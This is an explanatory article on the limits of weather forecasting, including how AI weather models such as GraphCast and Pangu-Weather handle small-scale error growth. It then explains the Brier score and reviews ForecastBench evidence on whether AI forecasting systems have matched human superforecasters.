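The small starting errors that lead weather services to run ensembles also limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. If you start two copies of a weather model from almost identical conditions, their forecasts will eventually differ as much as the weather on two random days from the same season. By then, a forecast for a particular day is no better than a guess. How much forecasts can still improve depends on how soon this happens and how much longer it would take with better measurements and models.

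### Why errors grow

In *Climatic Predictability*, Edward Lorenz (1975) reported that small errors in the models of the time doubled every two to four days. Suppose that wind errors double every three days, and that a forecast starts with an error of 1 metre per second (m/s) and becomes useless at 16 m/s. The error reaches 16 m/s after four doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. Halving the initial error allows one more doubling, which extends the forecast to 15 days. Making the initial error about a thousand times smaller allows ten more doublings, which extends it to 42 days. If the doubling time never changed, every halving would add another three days, and there would be no limit to how far ahead forecasts could reach.

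But Lorenz had argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales. A small cloud can form and vanish within an hour, while a large storm system lasts for days. Errors in the clouds soon reach their maximum, then disturb the larger winds around them. In 1975, he estimated that these errors would cause wind errors of about 1 m/s at larger scales after a day or so. In the example above, someone who knew the large-scale winds perfectly but not the clouds would therefore have an error of 1 m/s after one day and a useless forecast after 13 days, a gain of only one day.

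Measuring the clouds as well would help less and less. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) gives a simple version of the argument. It adds up the time that errors need to spread from features of one size to features twice as large, then twice as large again. For the kind of turbulent flow that Lorenz emphasised, each step takes about 1.6 times as long as the step before it. Suppose the step from 2,000 to 4,000 km takes four days:

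| Largest features with errors at the start | Time until errors reach 4,000 km |
|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 4.0 days |
| 1,000 km | 6.5 days |
| 500 km | 8.1 days |
| 250 km | 9.1 days |
| 125 km | 9.7 days |
| However small | Never more than 10.8 days |

The result depends on how the wind's energy is divided among features of different sizes. If the energy at wavenumber *k* (the number of waves in a given distance) is proportional to *k*^(−*p*), the time for each step is proportional to *k*^((*p*−3)/2), so the total is finite if *p* is less than 3. Lorenz's flow had *p* = 5/3. In the real atmosphere, *p* is close to 3 for features larger than about 400 km and 5/3 for smaller ones, so the steps get shorter only below that size. The total is still finite, but we can't work out its length from this calculation.

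People often use "butterfly effect" for any sensitivity to small changes. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* points out that the equations in Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaos don't describe how different scales interact. The argument for a finite limit comes from his 1969 paper.

### Estimates of the limit

The usual figure of two weeks is older than that paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days.

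In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit with ECMWF's physics-based model on a 9 km grid. They ran ten forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the starting conditions differed by as much as the real uncertainty at the time, and in a second set by a tenth as much. Every forecast used the same model, so they differed only because of their starting conditions. The forecasts in the first set became as different from each other as random weather after 10–12 days, and those in the second after 14–15 days.

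Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many days of useful forecasts a more accurate starting state would add. The last column below divides the gain by the number of halvings:

| Reduction in initial error | Number of halvings | Days gained | Days gained per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | Up to 5 | Up to 1.5 |

With a fixed doubling time, the last column would be constant. Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of errors with this equation:

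dε/d*t* = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, α is the rate at which existing errors grow, and β represents the errors that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep adding. The factor (1 − ε) slows growth near the maximum. When ε is very small, β dominates, so shrinking the initial error further hardly helps. According to the fitted equation, going far beyond a 90% reduction in the initial error would extend forecasts by only hours or even minutes.

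Small features become unpredictable much sooner than large ones. Zhang and colleagues put the limit at less than three days for features smaller than 200 km, five days below 400 km and ten days below 1,000 km. These estimates assume that the model's small-scale errors grow as they do in the real atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues got similar results from a US model with a 3 km grid, but had the resources for only one pair of runs. They suspect that errors will grow faster in more detailed future models, which would make the two-week limit slightly optimistic.

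Other methods give longer limits. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments with models detailed enough to represent thunderstorms, in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the midlatitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. They also cite an estimate of about 23 days for ensembles, which average out some of the random errors.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) cites an estimate that the butterfly effect will dominate only once initial errors fall to about 10% of their present size. Until then, errors already present in large weather systems matter more. Durran and Gingrich (2014) came to a similar conclusion from simulations of two winter storms.

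### Adjusting the starting state with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each with ERA5, the reanalysis used to train GraphCast. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the forecast's error, made those changes and reran the forecast. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then gradually longer periods.

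Adjusting the starting state to fit two weeks of weather reduced the mean squared error at day ten by 86% on average, which makes a typical error about 63% smaller. Each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, the fit covered 32 days, and the anomaly correlation for large-scale pressure patterns stayed above the usual threshold of 0.6 until day 27.5. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in analyses.

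Nobody could have issued these forecasts in real time, because finding the right starting state for 1 June required data on the weather for the rest of June. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors make large-scale weather unpredictable after two weeks, no starting state should lead to the right weather on day 25, but they found many that did.

However, the adjustments may have steered GraphCast towards a known answer without making the starting state more accurate. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its squared error fell by at most 21%, at day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which explains some of the difference, but much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's faults.

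Their follow-up makes the original result harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, 0.25% as many as GraphCast has, reduced the error at day ten by 86%. So adjustments made with hindsight could produce a similar improvement without changing the starting state.

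They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this rule, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's average error over ten days by 31%, compared with 79% without it, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 14%. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors in current AI models double every 33–37 hours. At that rate, a 21–31% reduction would extend the forecast range by roughly half a day to a day, even with starting states chosen in hindsight.

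Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit, because they can't tell how much of it comes from real corrections and how much from overfitting. Overfitting means adjustments that reproduce one month of weather but would not help with any other.

### Do AI models have a butterfly effect?

GraphCast may also be the wrong tool for finding the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. If fast growth of small errors causes that limit, a model that doesn't reproduce this growth will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

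Selz and Craig found this problem in Pangu-Weather in 2023, and tested six AI models for their 2026 study. They started five forecasts with differences only 0.1% as large as today's uncertainty. In a physics-based model with a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically realistic way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a Microsoft model, showed no fast growth. GraphCast showed some, but it looked like numerical noise and had little to do with rain. In two other models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different kind of processor. The test covered only one starting date, though it included the whole world.

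Vonich and Hakim reply that their adjusted forecasts matched the real atmosphere as recorded in ERA5, whereas the usual tests compare one model run with another. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than most researchers think. If so, the missing growth is not necessarily a fault. However, the match depended on hindsight, which weakens their reply.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. AI models train on data that leave out small, fast processes. The models can learn the average effect of those processes on large-scale weather without reproducing the errors they cause.

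Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well but had no butterfly effect. A model trained on all the variables at every time step had rapid error growth and was about seven times less accurate.

They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, errors grew much faster, somewhat like the butterfly effect, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. That version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so part of the difference may come from the model's own errors building up.

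This could explain why AI models predict large-scale weather so well without reproducing the butterfly effect, but it doesn't imply that the effect is absent from the atmosphere. A model without the effect can still forecast as well as today's observations allow, though it can't recover information missing from those observations.

The missing growth may matter little for current ensemble forecasts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* and found that uncertainty grew realistically at large scales. For features of about 400 km, three of the four had nearly the maximum uncertainty from their first forecast step, so they had little fast growth left to reproduce.

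### Errors in the weather records

Errors in weather records limit forecasts' scores, much as errors in experimental structures limit scores in CASP. ERA5 relies partly on a physics-based model with a grid of about 31 km, and where observations are sparse, the model's errors remain in the record. Vonich and Hakim's adjustments tended to strengthen the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so some of the adjustments may have corrected errors in ERA5.

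As with protein structures, the squares of independent errors add up:

measured error = √(forecast error² + reference error²)

Suppose the reference is typically wrong by 0.5°C, and a better model halves the forecast's true error:

| | True error: old model | True error: new model | Measured error: old model | Measured error: new model | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short range | 0.50°C | 0.25°C | 0.71°C | 0.56°C | 21% |
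| Long range | 3.00°C | 1.50°C | 3.04°C | 1.58°C | 48% |

Reference error therefore hides more of the progress at short range. The forecast and reference errors may also not be independent. An AI model that trains on ERA5, starts from ERA5 and is then compared with ERA5 can score well by reproducing ERA5's mistakes. Vonich and Hakim repeated 12 of their cases with a different reanalysis, MERRA-2, and found similar improvements, so GraphCast's training on ERA5 probably does not explain their result.

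Thermometers and rain gauges provide a more independent test, but they have errors too. They also measure the weather at one spot, while a forecast usually gives an average over a grid square many kilometres wide. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the difference between that spot and the square's average. The choice of reference can change the result a lot, as it did for WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts.

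For hurricanes, suppose the NHC's smoothed best track is typically off by 7.5 miles. DeepMind's 12-hour forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025 had an average error of 19.6 miles, so by the same formula their true error would be about √(19.6² − 7.5²), or 18.1 miles. At 72 hours, the correction would be less than half a mile. Errors in the best track would therefore explain little of the measured error, even at 12 hours.

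### How much room is left?

How much forecasts for the first two or three days can still improve depends on what is being forecast. For large-scale temperature and pressure patterns, errors in the analysis may hide much of any further progress. Hurricane track forecasts can still improve measurably, since a perfect 12-hour forecast would have a measured error of about 7.5 miles in the example above, well under half of DeepMind's. Forecasts of local storms can also improve, but features smaller than 200 km stay predictable for less than three days.

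Forecasts have the clearest room to improve between about three days and two weeks ahead. Zhang and colleagues estimated that useful forecasts could reach three to five days beyond the ten-day range of the time, and some of that gain has since been achieved. The full gain would take 30–50 years at the historical rate of a day per decade, or roughly 12–20 years at the rate of WeatherNext 3, which gained six hours in a little over a year. Better AI models alone may not be enough, because the five-day estimate assumes a tenth of the error in the forecast's starting state, which would require better observations or better ways of combining them.

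Beyond two weeks, there is probably little room to improve forecasts of the weather on a particular day, unless Vonich and Hakim's original interpretation is right. Forecasts of averages and probabilities can still have skill. Lorenz noted that sea temperatures change slowly and may make some kinds of weather more likely for weeks or months, and ECMWF reports skill beyond two weeks in its monthly and seasonal forecasts. We don't know how much better these forecasts could become, because the two-week estimates concern daily weather rather than, say, next month's rainfall.

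## How does the Brier score work, and what would a perfect forecaster score?

The usual score for forecasts of elections, wars and interest rates comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to score rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to announce something they didn't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. For yes/no questions, the modern version is:

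Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so scores on the original scale are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

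In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored about 0.095 on the modern scale. Someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21.

### The best possible score

Suppose an event has a true chance *p*. A forecast of *f* scores (1 − *f*)² with probability *p* and *f*² with probability 1 − *p*, so:

expected score = *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²
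= *p* − 2*pf* + *f*²
= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls the *p*(1 − *p*) term "irreducible randomness". It is the same for everyone who answers the question. The other term, (*f* − *p*)², is the squared error in the forecast probability. It is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

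Many plausible scores lack this property. If forecasters lost points equal to the absolute difference between *f* and *o*, someone who believed an event had a 70% chance would expect to lose 0.42 points by forecasting 70% and only 0.30 by forecasting 100%.

A prize for first place can also weaken the incentive to report honest probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football forecasting contests in the mathematics department at the University of York. Someone in third place with a few matches left may do best to exaggerate their forecasts and hope for luck. MacKay, who was leading the first contest near the end, switched to more cautious forecasts than the ones he had calculated.

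Even a perfect forecaster expects to score above zero unless every outcome is certain. Suppose half the questions have a true chance of 95% and half 70%. Someone who knows these chances exactly expects to score 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on the first half and 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 on the second, or about 0.129 overall. This is the lowest possible expected score for these questions, called the irreducible error, or floor.

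A forecaster who averages 0.149 on these questions is 0.02 above the floor. This gap is the average squared error in the forecaster's probabilities, so the typical error is √0.02, or about 14 percentage points. The forecaster might be off by 14 points on every question, or give exactly the right probability on seven questions out of eight and be off by 40 points on the eighth. Errors of 14 points are large for many decisions, but they add only 0.02 to the score.

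Luck can easily hide such a gap. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated a perfect forecaster on questions whose true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The median score was 0.167. With 300 questions, 95% of scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190.

### Reliability and resolution

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

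Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

To calculate them, group the forecasts by the probability given. Here is an invented forecaster who answers 100 questions:

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened overall. Half of them did, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

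Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared distance between each group's share and the overall share: 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.072.

Reliability is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the shares, so a lower value is better despite its name. Here it is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.008. The Brier score is therefore 0.25 − 0.072 + 0.008 = 0.186.

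This forecaster is overconfident. Replacing every 10% with 20% and every 90% with 80% would have reduced the reliability term to zero and lowered the score to 0.178. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical corrections can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution, which requires knowing more about the individual events. A forecaster who always said 50% would also have had perfect reliability, but no resolution and a score of 0.25.

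### Why the floor is usually unknown

Suppose a forecaster says 70% on 100 different questions, and 70 of the events happen. We can't tell from this record the lowest expected Brier score anyone could have achieved. It would be 0.21 if each event really had a 70% chance, or 0 if a better-informed person could have known which 70 events would happen.

We could estimate a loaded die's probabilities by throwing it many times, but we can't rerun an election. Hoessly makes the same point about patients, whose individual risks nobody can observe. A good score over many questions shows that the floor, which is the score a perfect forecaster would expect, is probably no higher than that score, but not how much lower it might be.

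Some people estimate the floor by averaging *f*(1 − *f*) over the forecasts. A comment on the forum post *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compares this average with the community's actual scores on Metaculus, a forecasting website. If the two agree, the forecasts may be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But in the example of the 100 questions, the estimate is 0.21 whether the floor is 0.21 or 0.

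The lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can achieve also depends on what information they may use. Before a central bank meeting, the public may reasonably see a 60% chance of a rate cut, while the committee members already know how they will vote. The lowest expected score is 0.24 for the public and close to 0 for the members.

As a question's deadline approaches, new information usually lowers the floor. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and tomorrow's debate will move it to either 80% or 20%. The floor is 0.25 before the debate and 0.16 after it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum author Dominus (2026) measured a similar effect in prices from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Across 3,175 questions, prices scored 0.084 ten days before forecasts were due and 0.077 on the due date.

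### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Because the best achievable score depends on the questions, a worse forecaster can get a better score on easier ones. In Hoessly's simulations, a model that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by 10 points had a median score of 0.064, while a perfect model of who smokes had 0.168. Osteoporosis was easier to predict because few people in the data had it.

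Even on the same set of questions, Brier scores are comparable only if they are the same kind of average. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) gives OpenAI's o3 model a score of 0.135 and expert forecasters a far better median score of 0.0225, but the experts' mean score on 157 of the questions was 0.157. A forecaster who always says 85% and is right 85% of the time has a median of 0.0225 and a mean of 0.1275, because the misses raise only the mean.

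The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI systems and people. The human baseline includes superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They made their forecasts in July 2024, before many of the AI systems existed, so ForecastBench has to compare forecasts on different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains how ForecastBench adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions.

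The idea is to compare people through somebody who answered both sets. In this invented example, A and C have no questions in common:

| Forecaster | Score on easy questions | Score on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | – |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | – | 0.19 |

A's raw score is 0.11 better than C's. But A beat B by 0.02 and C beat B by 0.01, so A's adjusted lead over C is 0.01. ForecastBench makes this adjustment for all forecasters at once on "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics. It fits a model with one number for each forecaster's accuracy and one for each question's difficulty. *An IRT forecasting model* also estimates skill and difficulty together, using methods from educational testing.

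This works only if B's skill relative to the others is the same on both sets. If B is bad at the hard questions, C will look better than it is. The comparison between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, relied entirely on such links because the two had no questions in common. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the result is partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' work, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

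For "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, ForecastBench subtracts the score of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's score. This assumes a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Dominus found that when the market's score rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.07. The adjustment therefore tends to favour people who had harder questions, though Dominus estimates this changes the superforecasters' result by less than 0.001.

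### The Brier Index

ForecastBench now reports its results on a scale where higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50, and one who is certain and right every time gets 100. The published Brier scores of 0.086 and 0.103 became indexes of 70.6 and 67.9, which fit the formula apart from rounding. The perfect forecaster in the example above, whose expected score was 0.129, would get about 64.

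The index differs from the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of 51.

The square root also stretches the top of the scale. Going from 50 to 60 takes an improvement of 0.09 in the Brier score, while going from 80 to 90 takes 0.03. When Kučinskas and colleagues switched to the index, their projected date for AI to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, although no forecast had changed. (In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had probably already reached parity on ForecastBench.)

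On a single question, forecasters can expect a better index score if they exaggerate their confidence, because the square root turns the squared error back into the plain difference between forecast and outcome. Kučinskas and colleagues corrected their post after readers pointed this out. ForecastBench averages the squared errors over many questions before taking the square root, which leaves forecasters little to gain from exaggerating and does not change their ranking.

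Index values from different dates are not comparable either. ForecastBench subtracts the market's score from a forecaster's, then adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which changes as more of them resolve. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. In August 2026 the average difficulty was 0.0769, so their adjusted score was 0.0596 and their index was 75.6. In April their index was 80.3, with the same forecasts and the same lead over the market.

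### How many questions does a comparison need?

If forecasters *f* and *g* answer the same question, the difference between their scores is:

(*f* − *o*)² − (*g* − *o*)² = (*f* − *g*)(*f* + *g* − 2*o*)

A different outcome would change this by 2(*f* − *g*), so luck matters less when the two forecasts are close. MacKay shows that if the forecasts typically differ by *δ*, the standard deviation of the average difference over *N* independent questions is at most *δ*/√*N*. For a true gap *G* to be at least two standard deviations, it is enough to have:

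*N* = (2*δ*/*G*)²

If the forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, this gives:

| True gap in Brier score | Questions |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 1,600 |
| 0.002 | 10,000 |

These figures assume that most events have a chance near 50%. If every event had a chance of either 5% or 95%, about a fifth as many questions would be enough. With the numbers in the table, the better forecaster will almost always finish ahead, but the measured lead will exceed two standard deviations only about half the time. A study needs about twice as many questions for an 80% chance of a lead that large.

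Using different questions for each forecaster makes the comparison much noisier. The Brier score Lu reports for o3 has a standard error of about 0.01 on 334 questions. If two forecasters each had that standard error on separate questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.014. If they answered the same 334 questions and their forecasts were 10 percentage points apart on each, it would be at most 0.0055.

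Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. One market crash can decide dozens of questions about share prices, and forecasters on ForecastBench give up to eight forecasts on each dataset question, for different dates. Suppose 400 forecasts come from 50 questions with eight dates each, and the score differences within a question have a correlation of 0.5. The formula used above for hurricanes gives 400 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), so the forecasts provide as much information as about 89 independent questions. Matching 400 independent questions would take 1,800 such forecasts.

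The superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions, which count for as much in their overall score as 521 dataset questions. If their forecasts on those 57 typically differed from a rival's by 10 percentage points, two standard deviations of the difference between their Brier scores on market questions could be as much as 0.026.

Another problem is that the winner of a contest with many entrants may be far from the most accurate. Aldous simulated 300 forecasters with typical errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 points. After 100 questions, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecasters never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score, and some of the many worse ones beat them by luck. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because real forecasters tend to make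 the same mistakes and the simulation leaves this out. Still, first place on a leaderboard with hundreds of entries is weak evidence that a system is the best.

### Rare events and the logarithmic score

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of ten. The error adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the expected score, the same as saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. An insurer would care much more about the tenfold error.

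The logarithmic score is −ln(the probability given to what happened), and lower is again better. It also rewards honest forecasts, but its expected penalty for the tenfold error is 0.014, about 87 times its penalty for forecasting 50.9% instead of 50%.

The two scores can also rank forecasters differently. If an event has a 10% chance, someone who says 0% has a better expected Brier score (0.10) than someone who says 25% (0.1125). The logarithmic score reverses that ranking, because the penalty for saying 0% is infinite if the event happens. The York contests later switched to the logarithmic score, and some players who gambled on certainty near the end finished with an infinitely bad result.

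## Have AI systems passed the best human forecasters?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how much respected analysts disagreed about the cold war and where it was heading, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock then collected and scored experts' forecasts. In 2011 he and his colleagues started the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. The project called the most accurate 2% or so superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, now sells their forecasts.

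ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is the best-known comparison between superforecasters and AI. Metaculus runs another, with its own professional forecasters. In both comparisons, AI systems were clearly behind the human forecasters in 2025 and roughly level with them by the summer of 2026.

### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, FRI gives AI systems 500 yes/no questions, half of them dataset questions built from templates and half market questions. One dataset question from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley record a month later. Another was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December. Some market questions are about one-off events, such as a person setting foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall difficulty-adjusted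 Brier score.

Bastani and colleagues describe two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tracks how well models forecast without search or other tools. The tournament leaderboard allows anything, including web search, extra training and combinations of several models, and FRI shows these systems the market price. FRI's claims about parity with superforecasters concern the tournament leaderboard.

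A system joins that leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts. It can appear on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. The preliminary ranking leaves out market questions, which make up half the test, so a system near the top may still forecast those poorly.

### From a clear gap to parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a score of 0.081, and the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The median forecast of the general public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best AI score was improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

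FRI then let outside teams enter. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that by January 2026 two of these teams shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One was xAI, which gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model tools for web search and programming, had it make eight forecasts for each question and averaged them. The other was Cassi AI, whose system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

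Grok's score was 0.102, no better than GPT-4.5's had been in October, but the superforecasters' adjusted score had meanwhile slipped to about 0.085.

AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On market questions, superforecasters still had a large lead in April, when their Brier Index was 80.3 and the best AI system's was 75.8. By the end of June, Cassi's system had overtaken them. On 16 July, FRI announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters overall. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, and the top three were from the company Torchcast.

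FRI called this parity because it could not statistically separate the best systems from the superforecasters. Cassi's system had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily get p-values like these, so they don't prove parity.

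Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions could also easily be due to luck. Dominus calculated in August that Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 on average (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035), so Cassi led by about 0.005. Because Cassi's system and the superforecasters answered different questions, we can combine the two intervals, which gives a margin of error of about 0.024 either way.

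On 11 August, Cassi scored 76.6 on the index for market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range instead of a single probability. FRI does not seem to have published results from that round by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

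### Is the human baseline too old or too weak?

The human forecasts all date from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters took part. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that FRI compares steadily improving AI systems with forecasts from a single date, made by people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to find fault, but some of its points are good.

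ForecastBench's 2024 baseline is probably below the best that superforecasters can do, and the strongest reason to think so is teamwork. Randomised trials in the original Good Judgment Project found that teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment says it normally puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question and has them challenge one another's reasoning. ForecastBench had about eight per question, and each had many questions to answer in little time.

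The lack of updating matters less. A forecaster who can revise a forecast as news comes in will beat one who can't, but the AI systems on ForecastBench also forecast each market question only once. FRI would have to let both sides update their forecasts to find out which is better at it.

A reader of Bastani and colleagues' post made the opposite complaint, that FRI was comparing a single AI model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than individual members' forecasts. This was a fair point about GPT-4.5, but it applies much less to the current leaders, since xAI averages eight forecasts and Cassi combines several models.

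The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because the AI systems have answered different questions. For market questions, FRI links the two sets through the market price, so the comparison depends on markets being about as accurate in 2026 as they were in 2024. Suppose market accuracy has since improved by 0.005, perhaps because traders now use AI. A system as good as the 2024 superforecasters would then beat the market by only 0.012 instead of 0.017, and would look worse than they did. If markets have become less accurate, the comparison makes AI look better than it is.

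FRI could try to avoid the problem by giving today's systems the questions from 2024, but the answers are now public, so a model may have learned them in training or may find them through a search. In a May 2026 review of AI forecasting, Metaculus describes such a test, in which a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111. The system's developers found that 1.65% of the search results leaked later information. That share is small, but so was the lead, and a single leaked answer can turn a 60% forecast into a 99% one. Telling a model to ignore the answers doesn't solve the problem either. Metaculus cites a study in which models told to do this still scored very differently from models that did not have the answers.

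FRI intends the new round to address the ageing baseline. Good Judgment expects that another round with the same design would only produce a baseline that also becomes outdated. That seems too pessimistic, because people and AI systems would at least be answering the same questions at the same time.

### Could luck explain the AI lead?

FRI has scored hundreds of AI entries against one group of people. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a forecaster who warned in an FRI survey that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Suppose ten systems are each a little worse than the superforecasters and have a 16% chance of ranking above them by luck. If the systems' results are independent, the chance that at least one ranks above the superforecasters is 1 − 0.84^10, or 83%. The real figure would be lower,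 because many entries use the same underlying models and answer many of the same questions.

Something like this may have happened in early 2026. In March, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, three of them had fallen below the superforecasters. FRI's analysis suggests that preliminary results are fairly stable, and 17 entries are stronger evidence than four. But all 17 are compared with the same human score, so if the superforecasters were unlucky with their questions in 2024, every AI entry looks better than it should.

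Dominus tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, against the market price on the day forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly better. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, but FRI had singled out Cassi's system for its high score, which may have been partly luck.

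### Do the questions suit machines?

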